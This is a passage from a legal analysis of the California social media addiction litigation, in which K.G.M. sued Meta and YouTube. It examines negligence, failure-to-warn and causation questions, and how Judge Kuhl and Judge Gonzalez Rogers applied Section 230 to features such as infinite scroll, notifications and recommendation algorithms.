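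Her reasoning is limited because it depends on young users, a company that knows of the danger, and features chosen for their effect on how long people stay. But whether these conditions are met is mostly a question of fact, so a game company that had done nothing wrong might have to hand over its internal documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before the limits protected it. A rule that no duty exists would end the case at the start. The verdict form does not fully preserve the limits either, because its first question is whether Meta was negligent, and a company can be negligent through inattention.

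*Kuciemba* is a better precedent for the companies than those they relied on. Kuhl cited it on foreseeability and moral blame, but the employer won that case. California's Supreme Court accepted that workers would foreseeably infect their families, but refused to impose a duty because of the burden on businesses and the courts. The companies could argue that a duty not to addict would be just as hard to limit. The plaintiffs' best reply is that Meta decides whether Instagram sends a child a notification at 2 a.m., whereas an employer cannot control how a virus spreads.

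Kuhl's rulings also show that bearing the cost of young people's social media use is not enough to sue under this duty. In June 2024 she dismissed suits by several school districts, as law professor Eric Goldman reported in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024). Goldman still "vigorously" disagreed with her decision to let the users' own claims proceed despite the Section 230 defense.

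### What carelessness means for a platform

Once a duty exists, the jury has to decide whether the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable company would have. The shift from judging the product to judging the company's conduct makes the most difference at this step.

Suppose two companies offer teenagers an identical infinite scroll. One tested it on young users, found no sign that it disturbed their sleep and kept watching for problems. The other learned from its own researchers that teenagers were losing sleep and left the feature alone because it increased advertising sales. Under either of California's design-defect tests, the two feeds should be equally defective or equally safe, because the jury looks at the feature and not at what the company knew. In a negligence case, the first company might well win and the second lose.

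A company's knowledge therefore becomes central, although a plaintiff only has to prove that the company should have known about the risk, so a company cannot escape liability by avoiding research that any careful company would have done. The Master Complaint alleged both that the companies had failed to test their features for safety and that, when they did test and found harm, they neither fixed the problem nor warned anyone.

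Motive matters less directly, because wanting to sell advertising is not careless and a company with the best intentions can still be negligent. But motive can help explain why a company rejected a precaution it knew about and could afford. It also matters for punitive damages, which require something worse than carelessness.

The plaintiffs could also still use the safer designs they had listed for their product claims, as examples of precautions that a careful company might have taken. They alleged that the companies could have prevented the injuries "with minimal cost" by leaving out certain features and algorithms. The engineering cost is probably minimal, since switching off autoplay takes little work, but the cost to the business may not be, because a feature that keeps people watching also earns money and may be popular.

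Negligence also covers conduct that is awkward to describe as a defect. The plaintiffs accused the companies of letting children under 13 sign up without a real age check, open several private accounts, and hide their use from their parents. A jury can treat these practices together as a careless way of running a business for children.

This flexibility came with a heavier burden of proof for K.G.M. Under the risk-benefit test, she might have been able to make the companies justify their designs, but in a negligence claim she had to prove their carelessness herself.

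### Causation and the high school comparison

The companies said it was unclear which plaintiffs had used which features. Their lawyers compared the plaintiffs to a teenager who had attended several high schools and sued them all, blaming abusive teachers, unsafe bus drivers, bullies and poor food, but wouldn't specify which school or which problem caused the injury.

Kuhl thought the comparison failed because each of the three young plaintiffs whose complaints she was considering had named the platforms they used and alleged that each had harmed them. One, M.P., blamed both Instagram and TikTok for compulsive use, anorexia, depression and anxiety. How much each platform had contributed was a factual dispute for later. She answered the question of which school better than that of which problem, since someone who used Instagram for years would have encountered nearly all its features at once.

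She also had to consider whether the connection between the platforms and the injuries was too remote to support liability. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's video chat application crashed into a family's car, and the court held that no reasonable person could conclude that Apple was responsible. The crash depended on the driver's own decision to use the application while driving. In the social media cases, the complaint alleged that the platforms addicted the plaintiffs themselves and that the addiction led to their injuries. A company could reply that users also make decisions, but that reply is weaker if the feature works by making it harder for a child to decide to stop.

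The jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M. In California, this means that it contributed more than trivially to the harm. It does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one, so evidence of a difficult home life would defeat her claim only if it persuaded the jury that the platforms had added little or nothing to the harm.

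### Three attempts to plead a failure to warn

The jury considered a separate claim that the companies had failed to warn users of the danger. The plaintiffs did not get that claim past a demurrer until January 2025.

The Master Complaint's two failure-to-warn claims failed in 2023 because the plaintiffs' lawyers had pleaded them as product liability. Neither side had paid them much attention, and the ordinary negligence claim alleged no facts about warnings. The judge left open whether the plaintiffs could bring a failure-to-warn claim that did not depend on the platforms being products.

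In January 2024, seven families tried to bring a claim for "Non Product Negligent Failure to Warn". Three of their complaints belonged to the same lawsuit as K.G.M.'s. Each complaint listed the claim under the heading "Additional Counts" but gave no facts to support it. When the companies objected, the families' brief cited several facts from the Master Complaint. Kuhl replied that "a brief is not an operative pleading" and dismissed the claim on March 27, but allowed the families to try again (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Defendants' Demurrer to Claims for Sex and Age Discrimination*, 2024).

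The companies' defenses depended on what the missing warning was supposed to cover. A warning that scrolling late at night can damage a child's sleep concerns something the company built, while a warning that strangers on the platform may encourage a child to starve herself concerns other people's behavior and speech. A company does not always have a duty to guard against other people's behavior, and Section 230 may protect it from liability for their speech.

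In the summer of 2024, the companies asked Kuhl to strike the Master Complaint's allegations about warnings. She refused in *Defendants' Motion to Strike Third-Party Misconduct and Online Challenge Allegations* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2024), because the families still had time to rewrite their claim when the two sides filed their briefs. She also discussed *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) there, in which the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a website for not warning her that rapists were using it to find victims. Her claim was about what the company itself knew, so it did not treat the company as the publisher of anyone's posts.

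The plaintiffs succeeded on their third attempt, on January 8, 2025. Kuhl held that anyone who creates a danger must warn the people it could hurt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Company Novel Design Claims Can Proceed in L.A.* (2025). That reasoning comes from general negligence law and does not require a product. The claim covered warnings to parents as well as users, as MLex reported in *Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap face California failure-to-warn claims* (2025). Kuhl also found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment bars liability for an app's own features (Scharf, *Social Media Apps Fail To Trim Calif. Mental Health Mass Tort*, 2025).

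By the time of the trial, the theory had become five questions in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). To find Meta liable for failing to warn, the jurors had to agree that:

- Meta knew, or reasonably should have known, that Instagram's design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it in a foreseeable way;
- Meta knew, or reasonably should have known, that users would not realize the danger;
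- Meta did not warn of it adequately;
- a reasonable platform designer or operator would have given a warning or instructions for safe use;
- the failure was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.

The jury could reach these questions even if it decided that Meta had designed and operated Instagram with reasonable care. A company may have good reasons to keep a risky feature and still owe its users a warning about it. The second requirement is not met if users already recognize the danger. This gives the companies an argument, because many teenagers now think social media is bad for people their age. The argument is weaker in K.G.M.'s case, because she was a small child when she started using YouTube in the early 2010s.

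### Would a warning have helped K.G.M.?

Her lawyers wanted a conspicuous warning rather than another paragraph in the terms of service. Their expert on warnings said that it should be "large" and "prominently placed". When Kuhl considered the claim against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, she gave one example of what a warning might have covered, which was that endless scrolling could harm a minor's mental health. ByteDance did not dispute that it had never warned of this.

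The companies focused on causation when they asked for summary judgment. Meta argued that K.G.M. could not show that a warning would have prevented or reduced her injuries, and pointed out that she had not read Instagram's terms of service before opening her accounts. ByteDance said that neither she nor her mother had read TikTok's terms or privacy policy. Google, which owns YouTube, argued she had no evidence that any warning would have made a difference.

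The argument is reasonable, since someone who ignores one document about an app may ignore the next, and a child who already uses the app while under the minimum age seems unlikely to stop because of a notice about mental health. If the features are as addictive as K.G.M. claimed, a warning would also do less good once she was using them compulsively.

In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Meta's Motion for Summary Judgment, or, in the Alternative, for Summary Adjudication* (2025), Kuhl answered that unread terms of service prove little about a warning that would be hard to miss. Nobody disputed that K.G.M. and her mother had never seen any statement or warning about Instagram's safety. Her mother learned of the dangers from the television program "60 Minutes", long after K.G.M. started using the apps. She testified that she would not have let K.G.M. have a phone if she had known earlier,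 and that "things would be different". Kuhl held that a jury should decide whether to believe this testimony.

The mother's testimony made the claim much stronger, because an adult might act on a warning that a child would dismiss. But she was speaking in hindsight and had an interest in the case. The 2023 complaint alleged that she had already forbidden social media and tried blocking software, so the companies could ask what a warning would have added. One possible answer is that a parent who disapproves of an app but might give in to a determined child may take away the phone if she thinks the app could make the child ill.

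It is less clear how a warning would have reached K.G.M.'s mother in time. A large notice inside Instagram would have appeared on her daughter's screen only after her daughter had a phone. To prevent the purchase, the company would have had to warn parents somewhere else, perhaps in its advertising or in the app store. In the TikTok part of her ruling, Kuhl reasoned more loosely that a jury might conclude that warnings would "eventually" have alerted K.G.M. or her mother. This could happen if other parents, teachers or journalists noticed the warnings first, or if her mother saw one over her daughter's shoulder. The warning would then have shortened the harm rather than prevented it, but that would still be enough for K.G.M. to win, since she only had to show that the missing warning contributed more than trivially to her injuries.

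The jury found for K.G.M. on the failure-to-warn claim against both companies. In her June 2026 ruling upholding the verdict, Judge Kuhl wrote that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about the harm its design features posed to minors. The Social Media Victims Law Center quoted the passage. Whether a warning would have changed what happened to K.G.M. is a separate question, and the evidence that it would have still depends heavily on whether the jury was entitled to believe her mother.

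## Separating design features from content

Meta and YouTube argued against both of K.G.M.'s claims, negligent design and failure to warn, that any harm to her came from content other people had posted. Section 230 and the First Amendment give the companies strong protection if that is true, but much weaker protection if their own features harmed her. Both defenses therefore depend heavily on whether a feature harms users regardless of the content they see, or only through that content.

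The plaintiffs' Master Complaint sometimes suggested that heavy use and content both caused the same harm. To explain eating disorders, it cited research linking them to the amount of time girls spend on the platforms, but it also blamed "thinspiration", posts that hold up extreme thinness as a goal. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's October 2023 ruling, Kuhl acknowledged both explanations and let the negligence claim proceed because the allegations about heavy use were enough to support it.

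### Two judges, two questions

Kuhl focused mostly on what caused the harm. She held that Section 230 did not bar claims over features that allegedly addict minors "regardless of the particular third-party content viewed". A notification that wakes a child at 2 a.m. disrupts her sleep whether it is about a friend's birthday or a celebrity's diet.

In a November 2023 order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California generally allowed a design claim despite Section 230 if the company could make the change the plaintiffs wanted without altering which posts it published. A company can label edited photographs without removing any, so she allowed that claim. But she found that Section 230 barred the claim over endless feeds, reasoning that a company could not give a feed an end without publishing less of what other people had posted.

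Each judge also considered the other's question. Kuhl noted that the plaintiffs were not asking the companies to publish or remove anything. Gonzalez Rogers allowed the claims over beauty filters partly because seeing her own altered face could harm a girl even if she never posted the picture. But the difference in emphasis explains most of the disagreements in the table below. "Allowed" means only that the judge let a claim proceed.

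| Feature | Kuhl, state court | Gonzalez Rogers, federal court, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Allowed the claim in 2023 | Barred it, because ending the feed would mean publishing less |
| Autoplay | Allowed the claim in 2023 | Barred it for the same reason |
| Notifications | Allowed the claim in 2023, citing notifications sent at night | Barred it for news of other users' posts, comments and likes. For news of a company's own awards, Section 230 did not apply, but the First Amendment barred claims over timing |
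| Likes and other rewards | Allowed claims in 2023 over rewards such as Snapchat's "streaks", which users feel pressure not to break | Treated news of a like as third-party content, but a company's own awards as outside Section 230 |
| Beauty filters | Allowed the claim in 2023 | Allowed claims over offering the filters and over not labeling the results |
| Age checks | Allowed claims in 2023 over secret accounts, and accepted in 2024 that weak age checks can be negligent under California law | Allowed the claim, because a company could use a child's age to alert her parents |
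| Parental controls | Allowed claims in 2023 that the companies had undermined parents' supervision | Allowed the claim |
| Recommendation algorithms | Allowed claims in 2023 over maximizing engagement, which she distinguished from deciding what to publish. In 2024, struck claims over recommending dangerous videos | Barred the claim |

The federal court barred design claims over endless feeds that the state court allowed. If K.G.M. had sued in federal court in Oakland, she could not have based a design claim on infinite scroll or autoplay, two of the features she blamed most directly. She could still have claimed that the companies failed to warn her about them, because Gonzalez Rogers held that a company could warn about every alleged defect without changing what it published.

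Carter (2023) wrote in *Social Media Is Addictive. That's Not a Crime* that "Silicon Valley mostly won" the federal ruling, although headlines that year presented it as a defeat for the companies. He had a point about the features most closely associated with addiction. Gonzalez Rogers has since applied the same limits in other cases. She held that Section 230 prevents the states from challenging infinite scroll and the display of likes, but not appearance-altering filters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Can't Escape States' Claims It Hooked Kids on Platforms*. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) limited the school districts' claims in the same way.

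The judge's distinction is narrowest for the claims about limits on how long a child could stay on a platform. She allowed the claim that the companies offered no tools for users to limit their own use, because a user who chooses to see less does not restrict what the company may publish. But she barred the claim that the companies had set no limits by default. Her order is not entirely consistent on this point, since it first lists missing default limits among the barred claims and later lists them among the claims that survive.

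### The July 2024 order

Kuhl was not always more generous to plaintiffs. Her July 19, 2024 order in Los Angeles Superior Court concerned seven other young people's complaints, six alleging sexual exploitation or abuse and one alleging injury from viral challenges. The companies asked her to strike ten groups of allegations, but these did not include infinite scroll or autoplay, so the order left intact the part of her 2023 ruling that mattered most to K.G.M.

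One group of allegations concerned child sexual abuse material. Kuhl found them "exceptionally concerning" but held that Section 230 barred claims over the failure to remove the material and over the lack of an adequate way to report it.

Gonzalez Rogers had allowed a reporting claim eight months earlier. She reasoned that a company would not have to take anything down just because it received more reports, since it could alert a government agency or warn users instead. Kuhl agreed that a better reporting tool would not in itself require removal. But she thought a company's reporting system was part of how it decides what to remove, and that Section 230 protects those decisions.

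The two judges disagreed about both reporting tools and infinite scroll because they asked different questions. A judge who asks where the harm came from will tend to bar a claim over a missing reporting button, because a harmful image injures a child through its content, however easy it is to report. A judge who asks what the fix would require will tend to allow that claim, because a company can add the button without changing any posts. For infinite scroll, a judge who asks the first question will tend to allow the claim, and a judge who asks the second will tend to bar it.

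They also disagreed about location tags, which can show strangers where a child took a photograph. Gonzalez Rogers treated the location as information from the user and barred the claim. Kuhl reasoned that the company creates and publishes the tag. Section 230 would protect the company if a child typed "I'm at the park on Fifth Street", but not necessarily if the app worked out her location and added it. This disagreement has little to do with addiction, but it shows that the judges must sometimes decide whether the user or the company created something before they can separate content from design.

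Kuhl was also willing to hold companies responsible for features that make it easier for other people to do harm. She listed location sharing, virtual gifts, weak age checks and accounts that are public by default. She held that under California law, a company can be negligent if its own conduct increases the risk that a predator will find a child. She considered separately, for each feature, whether Section 230 blocks the claim.

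### Infinite scroll from the complaint to the trial

Infinite scroll removes stopping points such as the last page of a magazine or the end of a web page, where the reader has to click to see more. The next posts load before the user reaches the end, so she keeps scrolling unless she decides to stop. The Master Complaint alleged that TikTok's version "makes it hard for users to disengage from the app". It also alleged that minors could not turn off autoplay, and that this put them into a "flow-state", an absorption in which people lose track of time.

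The companies replied in 2023 that any such engagement was "with user-generated content". Kuhl treated this as a disagreement about the facts. She wrote that a jury might well find that children became addicted because of the posts, but that the complaint blamed the platforms' design, which was enough at that stage. She gave the example of L.J.S., a boy whose parents said that he had used Facebook and Instagram in secret and lost sleep. He was obviously viewing content, but if the companies had encouraged constant use and made it harder for his parents to supervise him, the claim was about that conduct and not about their decision to publish any particular post.

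Gonzalez Rogers's reason for reaching the opposite result is open to question. She held that giving a feed a beginning and an end would "inherently limit" what the companies could publish. That is true if the feed stops for good after 50 posts, but much less clear if the user can press a button to see the next 50, because every post is still available. Turning off autoplay doesn't remove any videos either. People would probably watch fewer of them, but only because some would choose to stop, and she did not object to tools that help users stop.

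Her ruling is defensible. A newspaper that moves a story from the front page to page 20 is clearly making an editorial decision, even though it still publishes the story. A court that required pages instead of a continuous feed would be telling a company how to present other people's posts. Whether this counts as treating the company as the publisher of those posts depends on how broadly one reads the statute.

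By November 2025, Kuhl had K.G.M.'s testimony as well as her allegations. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) addresses Meta's argument that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to watch content. Kuhl answered that a company may be liable for harm from a feature itself, even if the feature may have "impelled a user to continue to consume content that proved harmful". K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, and Meta did not dispute that she had said so or object to the testimony. A user's own belief about what harmed her is not strong evidence, but it was enough to create a dispute for the jury. Meta could still argue at trial that the posts were to blame.

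This passage arguably goes further than the 2023 ruling. Suppose a girl opens Instagram at 10 p.m., intending to stay for 15 minutes, and puts her phone down at 1 a.m. She has lost nearly three hours of sleep. She has also seen 400 posts instead of 40, and many of them made her feel ugly. She would have lost the same amount of sleep if the posts had all been about football. K.G.M. similarly testified that endless scrolling made TikTok addictive and interfered with her sleep.

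The second injury differs because it requires posts that make a girl feel ugly. In 2023, Kuhl emphasized harm that occurs regardless of content, but her 2025 wording also seems to cover a feature that harms someone by greatly increasing her exposure to hurtful posts. A company has a better argument against this version, since compensation for seeing too many hurtful posts looks a lot like compensation for the posts themselves. The plaintiff can respond by pointing to the word "impelled". Her complaint is that the company made it hard for her to stop, so she needs evidence of compulsion as well as evidence that she saw many hurtful posts.

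Design was just as difficult to separate from content in expert testimony. According to Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, Kuhl wrote that many of the plaintiffs' experts had made the "unsurprising observation" that some posts can harm minors. She did not think this triggered Section 230, provided the plaintiffs did not try to hold a company liable "for allowing that content to exist". Jurors could therefore hear that some posts are harmful even though the case was not supposed to be about the posts, and much depended on how she instructed them.

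### Recommendation algorithms

A recommendation algorithm selects and orders the posts each person sees. Editors make the same kind of choice, so a complaint about the algorithm looks like a complaint about publishing. But the company also chooses the algorithm's goal. A decision to rank videos by how long each user is likely to watch looks more like design, because engineers make it before anyone knows which videos will rank highest.

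The plaintiffs in the federal cases relied on this second description. They alleged that TikTok's algorithm depends less on what a video is about than on data such as how long the user watches, so it picks the videos that will keep her watching longest, which may not be the ones that interest her most. They also alleged that TikTok may hold back a video it knows a user will like until just before it expects her to leave. They called this automated "attention farming" and said they did not want any content changed.

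Gonzalez Rogers was not persuaded. She wrote that deciding what to publish, when and to whom is a traditional editorial function, whether an algorithm or an editor does it. She saw nothing in Section 230 that limits its protection to companies that only want to inform people. If wanting to hold an audience were enough to lose that protection, any website that makes money by keeping its users interested would lose it. The plaintiffs had also suggested no remedy except changing when and to whom the companies showed posts.

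She is surely right about motive, since a tabloid editor who picks the front page to sell papers is still an editor. The comparison is weaker for a system that reacts to how long a child hesitates over a video, which no newspaper can do. But Section 230 has no exception for publishers who are especially good at holding attention, and the plaintiffs were in effect asking the judge to create one.

In 2023, Kuhl mostly avoided the problem by saying that the plaintiffs' claims about engagement did not "challenge algorithms that decide what content to publish". The July 2024 motion required her to address it. Some plaintiffs alleged that TikTok had promoted the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Others alleged that Google had recommended videos of children in bathing suits to adults who preyed on children. These plaintiffs argued they were suing the companies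 for promoting the videos, not for hosting them.

Kuhl struck these allegations because a California appeals court had recently held, in a case about scam videos on YouTube, that Section 230 protects recommendations. She called several federal judges' arguments for the opposite view "persuasive" but said that the California decision bound her. She also distinguished the videos from Snapchat's speed filter, which had itself allegedly encouraged boys to drive dangerously. Here, the danger came from particular videos and the decision to recommend them.

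A plaintiff in Kuhl's court may claim that a platform kept her watching to the point of addiction, but not that its algorithm hurt her by showing her a dangerous video. One algorithm can do both. The federal complaint described a depressed child who spends time on a video about suicide and then receives more and more of them. If she harms herself after watching them, her claim is about the videos. If she had instead lingered over a recipe, and the algorithm had kept her up until three in the morning with cooking videos, her claim about lost sleep would look like one about design, although the software had worked in exactly the same way. In practice, the distinction separates types of injury better than it separates features, and many plaintiffs will have injuries of both types.

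Kuhl never ruled separately on the algorithms in K.G.M.'s own case. Meta wanted separate rulings before trial on items including recommended content, and Google made a similar request, but Kuhl would not divide the negligence claim.

### Would a dull feed addict anyone?

The companies' most basic objection is that nobody can separate the features from the content. In their 2023 brief, they wrote that without the speech the features deliver, "Plaintiffs' alleged harms are inexplicable". If Instagram kept its endless feed, autoplay and notifications but showed only recordings of an empty parking lot, hardly any child would lose sleep over it. Children would return once the ordinary posts were restored. Only the posts would have changed, so they seem to be the cause of the harm.

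K.G.M.'s own testimony gave this objection some support. She said she used Instagram and not Facebook because she liked what she saw on Instagram. Meta owns both, and the Master Complaint alleged that all the platforms share many of the same dangerous features. If the features were what mattered, it is fair to ask why Facebook did not attract her too. Kuhl answered that a person may start using an app for one reason and be unable to stop for another. That is plausible, but showing that it was true of K.G.M. required evidence.

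The rulings this objection attacks also have critics outside the companies. Goldman disagreed with both the federal ruling and Kuhl's, and wondered in 2024 whether either would "survive the inevitable appeals".

One reply is to reverse the experiment by keeping the usual posts but dividing the feed into pages, turning off autoplay and sending no notifications at night. If children then put their phones down earlier, the features were contributing to the harm too. The parking-lot feed shows that interesting posts are necessary for the harm, but not that they are sufficient. California law requires only that the company's conduct be a substantial factor, so this is a good answer on causation if the evidence supports it. It is a less complete answer to Section 230, because a feature can cause harm and still be part of how a company publishes content.

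Kuhl also noted that courts have repeatedly refused to bar a claim merely because the injury would not have happened without someone else's post. Without posts, Instagram would have no users to injure, so such a rule would protect Meta from almost any claim by a user. Even Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted much of the companies' argument about feeds, rejected this "all or nothing" version of it. The beauty filters are the clearest counterexample, because a girl can spend hours altering photographs of herself without looking at anyone else's.

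By "regardless of content", Kuhl seems to have meant that a feature works with whatever a particular child enjoys, be it makeup tutorials, football or jokes. She observed that there was "no single type of content viewed by all Plaintiffs", unlike earlier cases in which a particular film had allegedly caused the harm. On that reading, the plaintiffs' complaint is not about any particular post, which makes the objection much weaker. The phrase could also mean that a feature would addict children even if there were nothing worth watching, but the parking-lot feed shows that this is false.

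The argument that a platform's design causes harm regardless of what the posts show works best for injuries that any sort of post could produce, such as lost sleep or compulsive use. It is much weaker for K.G.M.'s body dysmorphia. Football clips are unlikely to cause that condition, so she would have to attribute it to the filters or concede that the kind of post mattered.

The Master Complaint's comparison with a slot machine offers another reply. The pictures on the reels are dull, but people keep playing because they don't know when the next win will come. The plaintiffs alleged that unpredictable rewards create stronger habits than regular ones. If the timing of rewards can keep people at a slot machine, content is unlikely to be the whole explanation for why they stay on a platform.

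But a slot machine also pays out money, and few people would keep playing one that never did. The casino supplies both the prizes and their schedule, whereas on Instagram other people supply most of the prizes, such as funny videos, messages and likes, and Meta controls when they arrive. The analogy therefore supports a claim about timing better than a claim about an endless supply of videos. It best fits the federal complaint's allegation that Instagram may wait until a photograph has received several likes before notifying the person who posted it, to strengthen the notification's effect. Even so, Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 protects a company's decisions about when to send such notifications, because the notifications tell a user what other users have done.

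## The Section 230 defense

In both courts, the companies asked for a ruling that Section 230 barred the young people's claims entirely. Kuhl refused in October 2023 and again two years later in K.G.M.'s case. Gonzalez Rogers ruled partly in the companies' favor.

### The companies' argument

The companies argued that publishing includes deciding how to present other people's posts, not only whether to carry them. An editor similarly chooses what goes on the front page, how much appears at once and when readers get the next installment. On this view, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications are all ways of presenting posts, so a court that makes Meta pay damages for them treats it as the publisher.

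The statute's definitions, which the Los Angeles Superior Court quoted in a footnote to its 2023 ruling, give the argument some support. Section 230 covers, among others, providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and display or reorganize it. So Congress knew in 1996 that online services would select and arrange material, and it protected them anyway. But the definition determines only who may use the defense, not which of their actions it covers.

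The companies also argued that any harm to the plaintiffs came from the posts they saw. Before trial, Meta asked Kuhl to rule that K.G.M.'s claims about recommended content were "inextricably tied to third-party content and Meta's publishing activities". Google made a similar argument about the comments, recommendations and autoplayed videos K.G.M. had seen on YouTube.

Both points reflect a worry that plaintiffs could evade Section 230 by rewriting almost any complaint about a post as a complaint about the software that delivered it. A man defamed on Facebook could say that he objects only to the design of the feed that spread the lie. If that were enough, careful wording could get almost any claim past the statute. Federal appeals judges have therefore examined the duty a company allegedly violated rather than the name of the claim, an approach the Ninth Circuit set out in *Barnes v. Yahoo*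 (2009). California's Supreme Court has also read the statute broadly, finding in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) that Congress intended "blanket immunity from tort liability for online republication of third party content".

This argument is strong when applied to recommendations, where the company picks the posts, but weaker when applied to choices the company would have made whatever anyone had posted. Kuhl based her answer on that difference.

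### Which duty did the companies breach?

The companies began their briefs with Section 230, but Kuhl first determined what duty they owed under California law, then considered whether enforcing it would treat them as publishers. The order matters because a court can't tell whether enforcing a duty would treat a company as a publisher until it knows what the duty is.

In *Barnes*, Yahoo had agreed to take down a posting and then failed to do so. Removing a post is clearly a publishing decision, so an ordinary negligence claim over the failure would not have survived. But the Ninth Circuit let the plaintiff sue over the broken promise, because Yahoo had taken on that duty by agreeing to remove the post. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court likewise held that Amazon could be liable for a defective product that another company had listed on its site, because the claim concerned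 Amazon's part in selling the product rather than its publication of the listing.

Kuhl relied most on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the case about Snapchat's speed filter. The parents alleged that many users suspected Snapchat would reward them for recording 100 miles an hour or more, and one of the boys had used the filter minutes before the fatal crash. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because their claim rested on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which differs from a publisher's role of reviewing and editing submissions. The claim also did not depend on information from anyone else. Snap could have met its duty "without altering the content that Snapchat's users generate".

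Kuhl thought the same was true of the features in her case. A company can stop sending notifications at night, or let a child turn off autoplay, without changing any posts. The complaint about beauty filters is even closer to *Lemmon*, because the company supplies the tool and the child uses it to alter her own picture.

*Lemmon* is harder to apply to infinite scroll. The speed filter allegedly encouraged a boy to drive too fast before anyone had seen his picture, and it could have done so even if nobody else had ever posted on Snapchat. Infinite scroll, however, has nothing to show without other people's posts. *Lemmon* therefore supports Kuhl more on the kind of duty involved than on where the harm came from.

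*Lemmon* is also in some tension with Kuhl's holding that the platforms are not products, because the Ninth Circuit traced Snap's duty to its "distinct capacity as a product designer". The duty Kuhl recognized was the general duty of reasonable care, which newspapers and record companies owe too. The companies could argue that she adopted *Lemmon*'s result after rejecting its premise.

The plaintiffs can fairly reply that a duty everyone owes is not one a company owes because it publishes. But that alone does not defeat the Section 230 defense. A claim that a newspaper was careless in choosing its stories could rest on the same general duty, and it would plainly be about publishing. A court therefore has to look at what the company allegedly did carelessly, which brings back the dispute about whether presenting posts in an endless feed is a publishing decision.

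### Posts as a but-for cause

Lawyers call something a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Other people's posts are clearly a but-for cause of a child's addiction to Instagram, but Kuhl had good authority for holding that this is not enough for immunity.

The Ninth Circuit observed in *Lemmon* that publishing is "a but-for cause of just about everything" Snap does. If Section 230 barred every claim that depended on publishing in that sense, it would have protected the speed filter. It would also have defeated the claim in *Lee v. Amazon* (2022), which involved goods that exposed buyers to mercury. Another company had offered the goods for sale, and without its listing nobody would have bought them from the site. A California appeals court still held that Amazon could have to post a legally required warning about them.

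The court in *Lee* drew on *HomeAway v. Santa Monica*, a Ninth Circuit case about a city ordinance on short-term rentals. The judges in that case considered whether the duty would "necessarily require an internet company to monitor third-party content". Applied to K.G.M.'s case, this test would separate much of what she complained about from the claims that Section 230 most clearly bars. Meta could pause every feed after 50 posts without reading any of them, and it could hold back notifications until morning without knowing what they were about. But to keep posts that glorify extreme thinness away from a girl with an eating disorder, Meta or its software would have to examine the posts.

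Gonzalez Rogers had instead considered whether a change would reduce what a company published. Neither test is obviously wrong, and the statute doesn't mention monitoring or quantity.

Defeating the but-for argument shows only that the presence of posts does not automatically end the case. The plaintiffs still need a theory in which the company's wrong is something other than publishing those posts. In *Lee*, the missing warning concerned mercury, a danger in the goods themselves. The posts in an Instagram feed are much more closely tied to the feature, which exists to deliver them.

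### Three precedents for the companies

The companies cited three cases in which courts had applied Section 230 to features or algorithms. *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) was the most important. A man died from fentanyl in heroin he bought from a dealer he had connected with on a social networking site. His mother alleged that the site had analyzed posts and steered users toward groups devoted to drugs. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims.

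In *Doe II v. MySpace* (2009), girls sued MySpace after men they met through the site sexually assaulted them. The girls said they were not suing over anything the men had posted. A California appeals court replied that the girls wanted MySpace to keep predators from communicating with minors, and that Section 230 expressly protects a site's decisions about who may communicate on it.

Kuhl distinguished both cases by the source of the injury. In *Dyroff*, a man died because of a connection made through other users' posts, and in *MySpace*, men harmed girls they had contacted on the site. The young people in her case alleged that the features themselves had addicted them. The distinction works well for *MySpace*, because changing infinite scroll would not have stopped the men from contacting the girls.

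Kuhl's ground for distinguishing *Dyroff* is less secure, because that decision covered more than recommendations. The site had also emailed users about activity in their groups, and the Ninth Circuit described recommendations and notifications together as "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others". Notifications were a large part of the complaint before Kuhl, but she discussed the recommendations in *Dyroff* and not the emails. She could have said that an email leading a man to a drug dealer harms him through what he finds there, while a phone notification can keep a child awake before she reads anything. That distinction is reasonable, but it fails if sending a notification about a post always counts as publishing, regardless of the source of the harm.

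In the third case, *Prager University v. Google* (2022), a video maker complained that YouTube had restricted access to its videos and limited the advertising on them. It argued that the algorithms behind these decisions were Google's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. A California appeals court rejected this argument. Kuhl found the case of little relevance because it was about which videos to allow, and the plaintiffs before her were not challenging such decisions. She was right, but *Prager* does make it difficult for plaintiffs in California to argue that a recommendation is the company's own message, an argument that has since succeeded elsewhere.

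Kuhl claimed more than she needed to when she wrote in her ruling that Section 230 gives no immunity when a provider "manipulates third party content in a manner that injures a user". She relied on *Hardin v. PDX*, the pharmacy leaflet case. PDX's software had changed what the patient read, whereas infinite scroll leaves every post intact. If arranging posts counted as manipulating them, recommendation algorithms would also lose protection, but Kuhl held nine months later that they were protected.

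### What Congress wanted

Kuhl also relied on the policies Congress listed in the statute. One is to encourage technologies that "maximize user control" over the information people receive. Another is to remove disincentives to build parental controls.

She treated these policies as a reason not to extend the immunity beyond its plain meaning, but not as commands. A user who asks not to see certain posts and sees them anyway cannot sue based on a policy statement. If a company makes a child so dependent on an app that the child can no longer control what they receive, protecting the company does little for user control. The judge thought the tension that earlier judges had noticed between free speech and parental control disappears when a plaintiff claims that a company undermined parental supervision and does not object to any particular post.

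The companies can quote the same list, because Congress also wanted to keep the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and a damages award for the design of a feed is a form of state regulation. Congress tried to encourage parental controls by removing a legal risk for companies that offered them, whereas a negligence suit imposes a new risk on companies whose controls are poor. The stated aims therefore give modest support to Kuhl's reading. They help if the text is unclear, but they would not save a claim that treated Meta as a publisher.

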